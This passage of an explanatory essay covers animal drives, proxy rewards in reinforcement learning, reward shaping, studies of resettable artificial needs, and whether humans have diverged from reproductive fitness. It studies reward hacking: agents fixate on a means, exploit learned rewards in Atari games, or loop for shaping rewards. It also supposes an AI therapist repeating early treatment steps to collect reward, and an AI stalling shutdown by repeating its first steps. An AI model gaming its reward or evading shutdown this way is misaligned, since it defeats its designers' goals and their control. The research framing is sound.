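This result is good evidence for a limited kind of planning. The rats didn't need to practise pressing the lever while hungry. One group had only eaten the food in that state, and combined what they learned from this with what they already knew about the lever. A simple habit could not do this, since habits can persist after the food has become worthless. But the rats were planning only to get a food whose value they remembered. If they had been planning to get energy, or to stay alive, hunger alone would have been a reason to press.

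An animal can know that food is good and still not try to get it. In the 1990s Richard Palmiter's laboratory bred mice that couldn't make dopamine. The mice suckled at first, but within a few weeks of birth they stopped eating and starved, even with food beside them. Daily doses of L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, got them eating again. The untreated mice could still swallow food placed in their mouths, and when they drank, they preferred sweet water to plain.

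The mice may still have liked food but no longer wanted it enough to go and get it. They hardly moved at all, though, so their failure to eat may have been part of a general inability to start doing things. We therefore learn more from the experiment about what it takes to act on a goal than about what the goal is. Dopamine does affect which food an animal chooses, however. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes an earlier finding that animals preferred sucralose to sugar only if researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons when they consumed the sucralose.

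### One drive or several?

Keramati and Gutkin combine all of an animal's needs into a single number. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, think this misrepresents needs. A body has limits beyond which it dies, so they see a drive mainly as a requirement to meet rather than a quantity to maximise.

For example, suppose a day in a meadow gives an animal 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, while a day in its burrow gives no food and no risk. If the animal has to keep its average daily risk to 1%, it gets the most food by spending half its days in the meadow. No fixed reward for each kind of day would make this mixture the single best choice. If one place earned more reward than the other, the animal should spend every day there.

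An animal with a single drive might still go out when its energy was low and stay in after a good meal, so alternating between the two wouldn't show whether it had one drive or several. Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence from 2025 that several independent pathways carry reward signals from inside the body to the dopamine system. This fits the experiments on sugar and saccharin better than a single measure of need does, although the brain may combine the signals later.

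Hamidi and Deacon call replication the animal's terminal goal and its bodily needs instrumental goals. In the terms used here, replication is only the base objective. The signals in these experiments respond to sweetness, calories, the sight and smell of food, and the state of the body, and none of them represents offspring. The researchers weren't looking for a signal that did, so one may still exist. But a wish for offspring would not explain why a hungry rat prefers saccharin to glucose, or why it must taste a food while hungry before hunger makes it work harder for that food.

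The selection account therefore best explains what an animal is after when it eats. The animal has several ends, including pleasant tastes and relief from hunger, and their relative importance probably varies with its state and the food in front of it. It learns which foods and places provide these things, and planning helps it reach them. Keramati and Gutkin's model covers only bodily ends like these. As they point out, survival may itself be only a means to reproduction, and parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young, which no set point for energy or water would lead them to do.

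## When pursuing the means defeats the end

Marklund and colleagues give an example in which treating a means as an end, even to a slight degree, leads to the worst possible result. This error doesn't always do such harm. A rat that likes sweetness for its own sake usually still gets fed, and someone who loves a job for its own sake still gets paid. The error may even help, since rewarding the means can speed up learning.

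### Three states and a small mistake

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it gets no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability e and reaches the means, which gives it a reward of −1. It can then stay there, getting −1 again on every step, or move on to the end, where it gets a large reward, M. After one step at the end, it goes back to the common state.

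Suppose M is 100 and e is 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 over these 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the highest average possible. An agent that goes to the means and stays there earns −1 per step, which is the lowest.

Suppose a designer wants to encourage the agent, and gives it a reward of 5 instead of −1 for each step at the means. Under this proxy reward, moving on yields 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means yields 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will go to the means and never leave, so its true reward will be −1 per step.

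A payment of 5 is only a twentieth of the reward for the end, but a much smaller payment would do the same damage. If the payment is x, staying is better than moving on whenever

x > (x + 100) / 102

This holds for any x above about 0.99. The agent can spend at most about 1% of its time at the end, so a reward of 100 there averages only about 1 per step. It can spend nearly all its time at the means, where even a small reward adds up.

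Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make this kind of error lose so much reward. The agent can't often revisit the states with high reward, and it can often visit some state that has high value but a reward well below average. Changing the example shows how much each condition matters. If the agent left the common state half the time it tried, a round would take only four steps, and staying at the means would be worthwhile only if the reward there exceeded 33. If the agent could not stay at the means, and had to either move on or return to the common state, it would give up on the end only if the reward at the means exceeded 10,100.

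### How much confusion is too much?

The designer in this example chose the payment directly. Marklund and colleagues also define a more general error, in which the proxy reward mixes up the true reward of each state with its value. They say that a proxy r̂ conflates the two if

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

where r is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy, and β is a number above 0 and up to 1. They call β the degree of conflation. (The proxy may also differ from this mixture by a constant or a positive multiple, since neither affects which policy is best.)

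An agent at the means can expect a reward of −1 and then a reward of 100. We take the value of the common state as zero. To get the value of the means, we subtract the average reward per step, 0.97, from each of these two rewards and add the results, which gives 97.1. The same method gives 99.0 for the end. The means and the end therefore have almost the same value, although their rewards are −1 and 100. The table shows what happens as the proxy gives more weight to value.

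| Degree of conflation | Proxy reward per step for staying at the means | Proxy reward per step for moving on | True reward per step under the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 3.90 | 1.02 | −1 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 1.92 | −1 |

The agent's true reward drops abruptly as the degree of conflation increases. Conflation of 0.02 does no harm, but 0.03 is as bad as using a proxy that consists entirely of value. A designer who tested the agent with a slightly smaller error would get no warning.

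Theorem 1 in their paper states that, in general, for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that earns the most proxy reward has a true reward of −1 per step if M is large enough and e is small enough. For a minimum degree β*, the proof shows that e below β*/3 and M above 9/β*² are sufficient. These limits can be stricter than necessary. For a degree of 0.03, they require M to be above 10,000, but the table shows that 100 can be enough.

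The theorem covers only this three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version for future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real cases, where a proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The figure of −1 also depends on waiting at the means having a negative reward. If waiting there had zero reward, the agent would earn zero, the same as if it never left the common state, and would still miss everything it could have gained from the end.

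### Learning a reward from people's choices

A system that learns its reward function from people's choices can make this error by itself, as Alice's assistant might with vegetables. In a common method from 2017, a person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The method assumes that the more reward a clip contains, the more likely the person is to pick it. It then looks for the reward function that best explains the choices.

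But people also care about where a clip is leading. From the middle square, for example, the corridor robot can step left towards the key or right towards the locked door. Neither step earns any points, but the state after a step left has a value of about 5.3, compared with about 4.3 after a step right. Suppose a person compares the two steps by value, and the chance of picking the left one follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. The difference of 1.0 then means the person picks the left step about 73% of the time. A method that ignores the future can fit these choices only by giving the left square about one point more reward than the right one.

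This happens generally when people compare single steps from the same starting state (Theorem 2). With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward of each state equals its value, apart from a constant, so the degree of conflation is 1. This follows because both clips begin in the same state, so its reward cancels out and only the difference in value between the two next states can affect the choice.

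Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state world. An agent that maximises the learned reward will always stay at the means if M is greater than (1 + e + e²)/(1 − e²). When e is 0.01, M has to exceed about 1.01. Even when e is one half, so that the agent can reach the end quite often, M only has to exceed about 2.33. The error can therefore be serious even when the end is not especially valuable or hard to reach.

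Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the method learns some combination of reward and value instead of value alone. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since their example fails even with slight conflation. The theorem also assumes that people know the true values, but real data might come from people who don't look far ahead or who misjudge what a step leads to.

An older experiment shows how such an error might look in practice. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with reward functions learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key that would complete the level. It climbed to the top and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward, while the agent could stay on the top rung indefinitely. Both conditions from the three-state world therefore held.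 In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping to catch him. But it sometimes jumped and missed, so the learned reward may also have failed to distinguish catching him from nearly catching him.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar failure in an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one common treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion such as handwashing, first for a minute and then for longer. A system that learned its reward from professional therapists' sessions might get reward whenever a patient resisted for a minute. It could collect this reward repeatedly from a patient who never improved, whereas a cured patient would leave and the reward would end. The company would presumably notice and fix this problem, but the system might then find another early stage of treatment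 to repeat.

An AI system might avoid being shut down for a reason that does not depend on instrumental convergence. Suppose people want the system to shut down, and it learns to treat the steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves. It could then keep repeating the early steps and never take the last one.

### Paying for progress

In their standard introduction to reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. But designers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping.

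Two well-known cases show the risk. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to ride in circles, which kept earning it reward. In a boat-racing game described by Amodei and Clark in 2016, the agent was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. It circled and hit the same few targets repeatedly instead of completing the lap.

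Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without creating such loops. The designer gives each state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which can measure how far the agent has come. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets an extra payment of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount that the agent applies to rewards one step later. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the payment is simply the change in potential. If the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A, the payments are

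[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once around the loop, so the loop yields no net reward. For the bicycle, the potential could be the negative of the distance to the goal in metres. Riding from ten metres away to six would then add 4 to the reward, and riding back out would subtract 4. The original reward must have subtracted less for riding away than it added for riding back, or circling would not have been worthwhile.

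With discounting, the payments cancel in a similar way. The payment on each step adds the potential of the next state, and the payment on the following step subtracts it again. After T steps, only the two ends of the chain remain:

total payment = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as the agent continues, and the total approaches −Φ(first state). This amount depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy does not change.

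The same method makes the rewards in the three-state world harmless. Suppose the potential is 0 in the common state, 5 at the means and 10 at the end, with no discounting. The table compares the resulting rewards with a reward of 5 for every step spent at the means.

| What the agent does | Payment for being at the means | Payment for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives at the means | 5 | 5 |
| Stays there for another step | 5 | 0 |
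| Moves on to the end | 0 | 5 |
| Goes back to the common state | 0 | −10 |

Both schemes reward the agent for reaching the means, but only the first gives it a reason to stay there. Under the second, an agent that stayed would get 5 once and then lose the usual 1 per step.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the original reward. A designer who knows enough about a particular environment may still be able to use other added rewards safely. For example, a reward for being at the means does little harm if the agent can't stay there.

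Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the result another way: for methods such as Q-learning, rewarding an agent for progress has the same effect on its learning as adding the potentials to its initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring. These rewards therefore give the agent a better first guess about which states are useful, which experience can correct. A reward for being at the means, by contrast, stays in the reward function however much the agent learns.

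People's feedback could be harmless for the same reason if it measured how good an action was compared with the best available action. Every best action would score zero and every worse one would score below zero, so no loop could score above zero. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues, who noted that such a reward function preserves the best policies. But agents in the study's experiments did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this function.

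### When the agent can't find the best policy

Ng and colleagues' guarantee is about the best policy, so it doesn't cover an agent that can't find that policy. Suppose the corridor robot looks only one move ahead, and the designer sets the potential higher the closer the robot is to the prize. The robot gains reward for each step to the right and loses it again for each step to the left. Without the key, it will go to the locked door and stay there, because any move away from the door loses reward. A robot that planned the whole route would go back for the key, because its plan would include regaining the lost reward on the return trip.

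Even the short-sighted robot would succeed with a better potential. If the designer used the true value of each state as the potential, the best next move would always look best, so the robot would only need to plan one move ahead. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the problem.

Rewards for progress can't help an agent that plans perfectly but has an inaccurate model of the world. Sorg and colleagues also put their worm-hunting bird in a small grid with a dark room in the middle. The room covered two squares, and the bird couldn't tell which one it was in. When it got rewards only for eating, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because it expected to come out on the other side sometimes. It ate about 0.014 worms per step.

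The bird had already found the best plan for the world as it understood it. Rewards for progress would not change that plan, because they preserve the best policy in any world, even one the bird has imagined. The bird needed a reward that did not cancel out when it returned to where it started. The best reward function that Sorg and colleagues found rewarded eating but also penalised the bird for being in places where its predictions kept failing. With this reward, the bird took the long way around the room and ate about 0.090 worms per step, almost as many as the best bird that avoided the room.

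Avoiding confusing places is only a means to finding worms, and a bird that understood the room would not need to do it. But treating this means as an end increased the number of worms eaten more than sixfold. Rewards that don't cancel out around a loop trapped the agent in the three-state world, but the same property freed the bird. A designer who gives an agent an extra end has to know something about the agent's weaknesses as well as its environment.

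### Needs that an agent can reset

Hunger partly protects an animal from eating endlessly, because each bite is worth less as the animal fills up. Some writers think AI systems would be safer with goals of this kind. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* argues that an agent with a bounded, fairly easy goal has much less incentive to seek power than one that always wants more.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a bound on reward also keeps an agent working on its task. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in DoorKey-8x8, a small grid world. It earned a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal. It also had three artificial needs that grew over time, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, and it earned reward for relieving them, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger.

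Each need started at 0.5, so the total drive, which was the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. The reward at each step was the fall in this drive, so the rewards cancelled in almost exactly the same way as rewards for progress. If a need grew and the agent then relieved it, the agent only regained the reward it had lost. It could therefore never earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one attempt.

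Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that reset all three needs to zero without penalty. The agent learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset. In a second grid world, it learned the task in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

The agents would have earned more by reaching the goal. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first world and found that the best course was to use the reset once or twice and then reach the goal. This earned at least 1.46 in every layout, while an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. The trained agents earned about 0.7. They kept their needs low but acted almost at random, often picking up the key without opening the door. So the bound removed the incentive to abandon the task, but the agents still failed to learn the task.

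Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that chooses among the seven actions at random will press the reset about 91 times in 640 steps. That keeps its needs low and may earn it most of the available 0.75 before it has learned anything. It rarely reaches the goal, and the frequent small rewards for relief may keep it from learning from those occasions.

A comparison with agents that had no artificial needs suggests that the reset made the reward tied to those needs harmful, not merely useless. Agents rewarded only for the task learned it in 11 of 20 runs. Agents that also had needs learned it in all 20 runs without the reset, but in only one with it.

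A large enough penalty for pressing the reset solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, but with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing at the higher penalty and that only about 3 runs would succeed.

Even without a reset, some agents got stuck on a means. When the needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 agents in the first world kept repeating actions such as picking up and dropping the key, and most of these agents did not learn to reach the goal. When the needs grew much more slowly, none got stuck. Repeating these actions brought no overall gain, because each pickup only made up for what the agent had lost while the need was growing, and the other needs went unmet. Agents in the second world repeated such actions early in training but almost always stopped. Getting stuck also depended on a technical setting of the learning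 algorithm, so it is not a general result of giving an agent needs.

### Drives selected by search

A designer made these needs by hand. A search that tested many needs might have produced better ones, as a search did in the experiments on optimal reward functions. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tried this with four drives: seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing doors and boxes. The search varied how much each drive mattered, how much one event relieved it, and how quickly it grew back.

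The search tested 240 combinations on two tasks. Half the combinations were chosen at random and half by a method that builds on earlier successes. Metoyer then trained new agents with the best combination from each half, including on a task not used in the search. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, with 20 runs in each case.

| Extra reward | DoorKey-8x8, used in the search | Held-out task |
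|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.004 |
| Novelty | 0.603 | 0.064 |
| Best drives from the random half | 0.867 | 0.298 |
| Best drives from the other half | 0.837 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.768 |

The selected drives helped a great deal on the new task, which also required a key and a door. But only 4 of the 20 runs with the better set learned it reliably, compared with all 20 runs with the hand-designed needs. This comparison favoured the hand-designed needs, because on that task they responded only to the key and the initially locked door. On the other task used in the search, where the hand-designed needs had no such advantage, they scored 0.073 and the selected drives scored 0.349.

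Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey-8x8, with and without a free reset, using the drives that had done best on the held-out task. The average success rate was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it, again over 20 runs each. The 0.136 was also below the 0.286 that agents achieved with no extra reward, though those runs started from different random seeds.

By the end of training, the agents pressed the reset on only about 8% of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random, yet they collected nearly all the reward their drives could provide. As in the earlier study, most failed to learn the task.

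The evidence is narrow. Both studies have the same sole author and use one learning algorithm in small grid worlds, and Metoyer tested the reset on only one selected set of drives and one task. The reset also carried no penalty and was always available, whereas most real shortcuts have some drawback, and the earlier study found that even a modest penalty could bring the agent back to the task.

The failure arose because the search favoured drives that helped agents learn in worlds without a reset and could not reject drives that a reset would make harmful. Metoyer recommends adding the shortcuts that designers can foresee to the worlds they use in the search, but this would not protect an agent from shortcuts that nobody foresaw.

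## Have humans and other animals departed from reproductive fitness?

Natural selection has a similar limitation to Metoyer's search, because it can favour a drive only for its effects in environments where animals have lived. Diet drinks, which separate sweetness from calories, and contraceptive pills, which separate sex from having children, came long after the drives for sweetness and sex evolved.

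People who disagree about whether human behaviour has diverged from reproductive fitness often measure different things. Some point to the total population, now more than eight billion, which would be an odd result if human behaviour had stopped serving reproduction. Others conclude that it has diverged by comparing the number of descendants a person leaves with the number that person could have left.

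### Sweeteners, contraception and smaller families

Tastes for sugar and fat served people well when calories were scarce, but they now make many people ill. This is good evidence that these tastes don't reliably promote health, but weak evidence about reproductive fitness, since heart disease and diabetes mostly develop after people have had children. A diet drink probably doesn't affect how many children someone has.

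Contraception directly affects reproductive fitness. Chapman and Lummaa (2024), in *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition*, report that average family size in Finland fell from 5.53 in the 1760s to 2.15 in the 1970s. The United Nations put the world average at about 2.3 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population in which few children die needs about 2.1 births per woman to maintain its size, and more than half of all countries are below that level.

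Birth rates overstate how much family size has fallen, because many children in eighteenth-century Finland died young. Stronger evidence of a departure from reproductive fitness is that people have had smaller families as they have become richer. Many couples who could afford to raise six children have one or two. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) note that successful men tend to have more children in traditional societies, but that this link is weaker or even reversed in modern ones.

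### Beetles on beer bottles

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles resembled a female's wing covers because they were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base. Before people started throwing bottles away, a male that approached something large, brown and bumpy had probably found a female.

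Ecologists say an animal is in an evolutionary trap when a cue that used to be reliable leads it to a choice that now harms its survival or reproduction, although better choices are available. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea but may now be a lit road. Mayflies lay eggs on asphalt, which reflects polarised light much as water does.

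These animals have clearly lost fitness, since eggs laid on a road will not produce another generation. They may also be making a mistake, because a male beetle might prefer a real female if he could tell the difference. A couple using contraception, however, know what it does. Traps show that a proxy for fitness can stop working, and contraception also shows that people who understand this may not mind.

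### Does a large population count as success?

In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell argues that evolution succeeded with humans. He measures fitness by the number of copies of a species' genes, and by this measure humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape.

Cannell accepts that people pursue proxies for fitness, such as sex and status. But he concludes that any mismatch between these proxies and fitness has had little effect, because pursuing them has shaped the modern world, where human genes are extremely common. He doesn't treat childless people as counterevidence, because in many species only a small fraction of individuals ever reproduce, and he thinks a population can serve fitness well even if most of its members don't.

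One objection is that a large population is a poor measure of what selection favoured within it. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not they make the species more numerous. For example, a gene might always give its carriers 10% more children than other people but lower everyone's number of children as it spreads, perhaps because carriers take food from their neighbours. At first, carriers have 2.2 children on average and everyone else has 2. By the time everyone carries the gene, competition has cut carriers' average by 30%, to 1.54. The gene has taken over because carriers did better at every stage, but the population is now shrinking.

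Cannell's critic in the dialogue also suspects that human population growth was a by-product. People developed farming and medicine for their own reasons, and the power these gave them is useful for almost any goal. To find out what people want, we should look at what they do when they no longer have to struggle for the means to get it. Rising wealth has brought people close to that point, and they have mostly used the freedom to have fewer children.

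The critic argues that a man who wanted only to spread his genes would be eager to donate sperm, but few men are. Cannell answers that some men go to great lengths to donate, for little or no pay, and a few have committed crimes to do it. He also mentions Elon Musk, who has many children. The critic grants that a few people may be maximising their fitness, but doubts that Musk is, since he could have far more children by donating sperm. The critic is also revolted by the idea of a humanity made up entirely of the critic's own copies, which a fitness-maximiser would consider ideal.

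Some people defend Cannell by arguing that falling short of a maximum isn't failure. Someone with $100 billion hasn't failed at being rich merely because it might be possible to own $100 trillion. This is a fair point about success, but it doesn't settle what the person is trying to do. If he keeps turning down free money, he probably isn't trying to get as rich as possible.

By the end of the dialogue, the critic also concedes that it doesn't make much sense to say that evolution has a utility function or that humans are misaligned with it, because evolution doesn't plan ahead. The critic still holds that many generations of selection for fitness produced people who pursue other things, which doesn't depend on evolution having goals.

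### Was fitness ever the target?

Another argument that animals have not departed from reproductive fitness is that fitness was never the goal of selection. Suppose a breeder who prefers light moths has 100 moths, each with two copies of a gene that controls colour. They carry 120 copies of the light version and 80 of the dark version. The breeder selects all 36 light moths, 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. If each selected moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation has 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones, so the light version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

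Each original light copy has left 45 copies on average, and each dark copy has left 32.5. These figures are the fitnesses of the two versions. The breeder was selecting for light moths, not for fitness, and the figures only measure how strong that selection was. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues similarly about biology in general that fitness, under each of its four major definitions, can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. This explains why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

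In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Birds in England used to catch dark peppered moths more easily than light ones. When factory soot blackened the moths' surroundings, light moths became easier to see, and when the air became cleaner, light moths regained the advantage. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so its descendants spread. Once all the plants have trunks, they shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

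The comparison with the breeder is imperfect because the breeder's choice of colour determines the moths' chances of breeding, whereas in nature a colour spreads because it helps moths survive. If soot had turned the trees green, selection would have favoured green moths. The favoured colour changes, but it is always one that helps moths leave more copies of their genes, so it seems reasonable to call fitness the base objective.

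### The same drives in a different world

People who reject the idea of a departure also point out that humans still have the drives that selection gave them. The desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby dies if nobody looks after it. So selection also favoured wanting to have children and care for them, and most people still have these desires. In one 2022 study, 78% of those polled had children or wanted them.

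People have long limited the size of their families. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. During fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children long distances and feed them into their teens, and they have smaller families than farmers, whose children start working early. Children are also expensive to raise in modern cities, so people there may be applying an old rule of having fewer children when they are harder to provide for.

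The Swedes whom Goodman and colleagues studied were born between 1915 and 1929 and had only 1.7 children on average. Most were past the usual age for starting a family when the pill went on sale in the 1960s, which is a good reason to doubt that the pill caused the whole fall in family size.

People can keep all their old drives and still diverge from reproductive fitness. Those who think humans have departed from fitness argue that the same drives now have different results. A forager who kills a newborn may save its older brother, and so end up with no fewer surviving children. A couple in Stockholm who stop at one child are not usually saving that child's life, so their choice serves fitness only if it leads to more descendants later.

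### Do small families pay off later?

Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that having as many births as possible does not maximise reproductive success. Parents have limited time and food, so each extra child may leave less for the others. Suppose an only child would have two children, and each sibling lowers that number by a fixed share of the original two. The table shows how many grandchildren the parents would have in total.

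| Children in the family | Grandchildren if each extra sibling costs 5% | If each costs 20% | If each costs 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

If each extra sibling lowers a child's reproductive success by 5% of an only child's, the number of grandchildren rises until there are ten children. Two children produce more grandchildren than three only if the reduction is more than 25%. So evidence that siblings compete doesn't show that small families maximise fitness unless it also shows that the competition is severe.

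In the past, having fewer children sometimes led to more descendants. Genealogies from Quebec, covering the sixteenth to the eighteenth centuries, include couples whose first child arrived 38 weeks after the wedding, a sign of high fertility. Moderately fertile couples had about half a child fewer than these couples but about 0.65 more grandchildren, and the gap in descendants widened in later generations. How soon a couple conceives depends partly on chance, and the researchers used this variation to make it less likely that parents' wealth or health explains the result.

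If a small modern family gives each child more education and money, and these advantages pass down the generations, its descendants might eventually outnumber those of a large family. Goodman and colleagues tested this idea with records of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital and all their registered descendants up to 2009.

Small families brought social advantages. Children from families of one or two had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than children from families of seven or more, and were more likely to go to university. Smaller benefits were still visible two generations later.

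Coming from a small family did not lead to more descendants. It made no clear difference to whether later descendants survived to 16 or married by 40, and those descendants did not have more children. Among the people born at the hospital, those who had more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. The relationship was close to a straight line, with no sign of levelling off even in the largest families.

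Many of the descendants were still young in 2009, so Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness. They worked out how many more children each living descendant could expect, multiplied this by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the original person, and added up the results. For example, a great-grandchild who can expect 1.6 children and has an eighth of the person's genes adds 0.2. This estimate also rose steadily with the person's number of children, with a correlation of 0.84. Its correlation with the number of grandchildren was 0.97.

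A much longer record supports using these simple counts. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, describes a study of 3,475 people born in Glarus between 1575 and 1735 that traced their descendants to 1990. The number of grandchildren best predicted a person's long-term genetic contribution, and the number of children was a satisfactory predictor.

The Swedish result has two main weaknesses. Parents with more money or better health may have chosen to have more children, which could hide the disadvantages of each extra child. The researchers adjusted for several differences, but they did not assign family sizes at random. Small, wealthy families might also do best in a rare disaster of a kind that the century of Swedish records doesn't include.

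Studies of other populations disagree about how much siblings reduce one another's fitness. Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, found that over two centuries each extra sibling shortened a person's life on average and lowered their fitness, though the effect changed over time. *Life-history tradeoffs in a historical population (1896–1939) undergoing rapid fertility decline* found no evidence of such an effect. As the table shows, the best family size might be far above two even if extra siblings do lower fitness.

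Parents might also be following a simpler rule, such as making sure that at least one child grows up. Reducing the risk of raising none to about 1% takes five births if 60% of children survive, but only one if 99% survive. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* (Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa, 2012) studied about 2,000 Finnish mothers whose first births fell between the 1880s and the 1970s. As more children survived, mothers needed fewer births to keep this risk low, and they later had fewer. The rule would have served fitness fairly well when many children died. Now parents who follow it can stop long before another child would reduce their number of descendants.

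The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's explanation fits the Swedish results better than a delayed payoff does. He argues that selection made people strive for wealth and status because these used to bring more surviving children. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost unlimited time and money on their own or their children's status, which leaves less for having more children. If Kaplan is right, status is a built-in end that now competes with the base objective it used to serve. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares his account with others, including the view that contraception has separated sex from reproduction too recently for selection to respond. Neither account treats low fertility as adaptive.

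### What counting children can't show

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, criticised Darwinian anthropologists, including Paul Turke and Robin Dunbar, for relying on counts of this kind. They studied whether people's behaviour increased their reproductive success. Symons thought this told them little about the human mind. The taste for sugar, for example, is an adaptation whether or not it helps people to reproduce today.

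Counting offspring can even make a useful trait look harmful. If fever helps fight infection, people with the highest fevers may still have fewer children than healthy people, because they were the sickest to begin with. A trait can also increase reproduction today for reasons unrelated to why it evolved. This is also a problem for Cannell's argument, because a large population doesn't show that human drives still do what they evolved to do.

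Symons discusses tobacco and cannabis use among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. An Efe smoker might walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, for a supply that would last 12 hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men were less likely to find wives. Because these drugs were new to the Efe, Symons saw no reason to expect the hidden benefit that a researcher who assumes behaviour is adaptive would have to look for. He thought the drugs' effects on the brain, like the appeal of fast food, could teach us about the drives themselves.

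He also warned against calling the whole modern environment new. Gravity and conditions in the womb have changed little. Anyone who blames novelty for a behaviour has to say which feature of the environment changed and which evolved mechanism depended on it.

Okasha's argument leaves open whether fitness could literally be an animal's goal. He asks whether talk of what honeybees "want", if not literally true, is a human bias that science should drop or a useful way of thinking about evolved traits. It could be useful because a biologist can predict an animal's behaviour by imagining what a fitness-maximiser would do, without supposing that the animal is one.

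Okasha also describes two marks of goal-directed systems that the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed. Such a system can reach its goal by different routes, and it compensates for disturbances. The body's control of water in the blood has both marks. Human behavior doesn't fit them well if we treat reproductive fitness as its goal. A woman who takes the pill doesn't usually find another way to pass on her genes. Couples who can't conceive often look for another route, but some adopt, which satisfies their wish for a child without passing on their genes.

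### Which evidence would settle it

The question of whether humans have departed from fitness has different answers depending on the measure and on what we compare it with.

| Question | Answer so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Have humans failed to multiply? | No | Population counts, which already answer it up to the present |
| Would larger families leave people with more descendants? | Probably, in modern Sweden | Records over many generations elsewhere, especially where chance changed family size, as when twins are born |
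| Do people use today's options as a fitness-maximiser would? | Mostly not | Seeing how many people take up safe, free ways to have more genetic children without raising them |
| Have people lost the drives that selection favoured? | Apparently not | Comparing what foragers, farmers and city dwellers want when children cost them the same |
| Is fitness literally an animal's goal? | There is no good evidence that it is | Finding an inner state that tracks descendants and guides behaviour towards having more |

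The third question matters most for whether eating and sex are instrumental goals, because it distinguishes people who want reproductive fitness from people whose desires only promoted it in the past. The population could be large in either case.

### Selection is still at work

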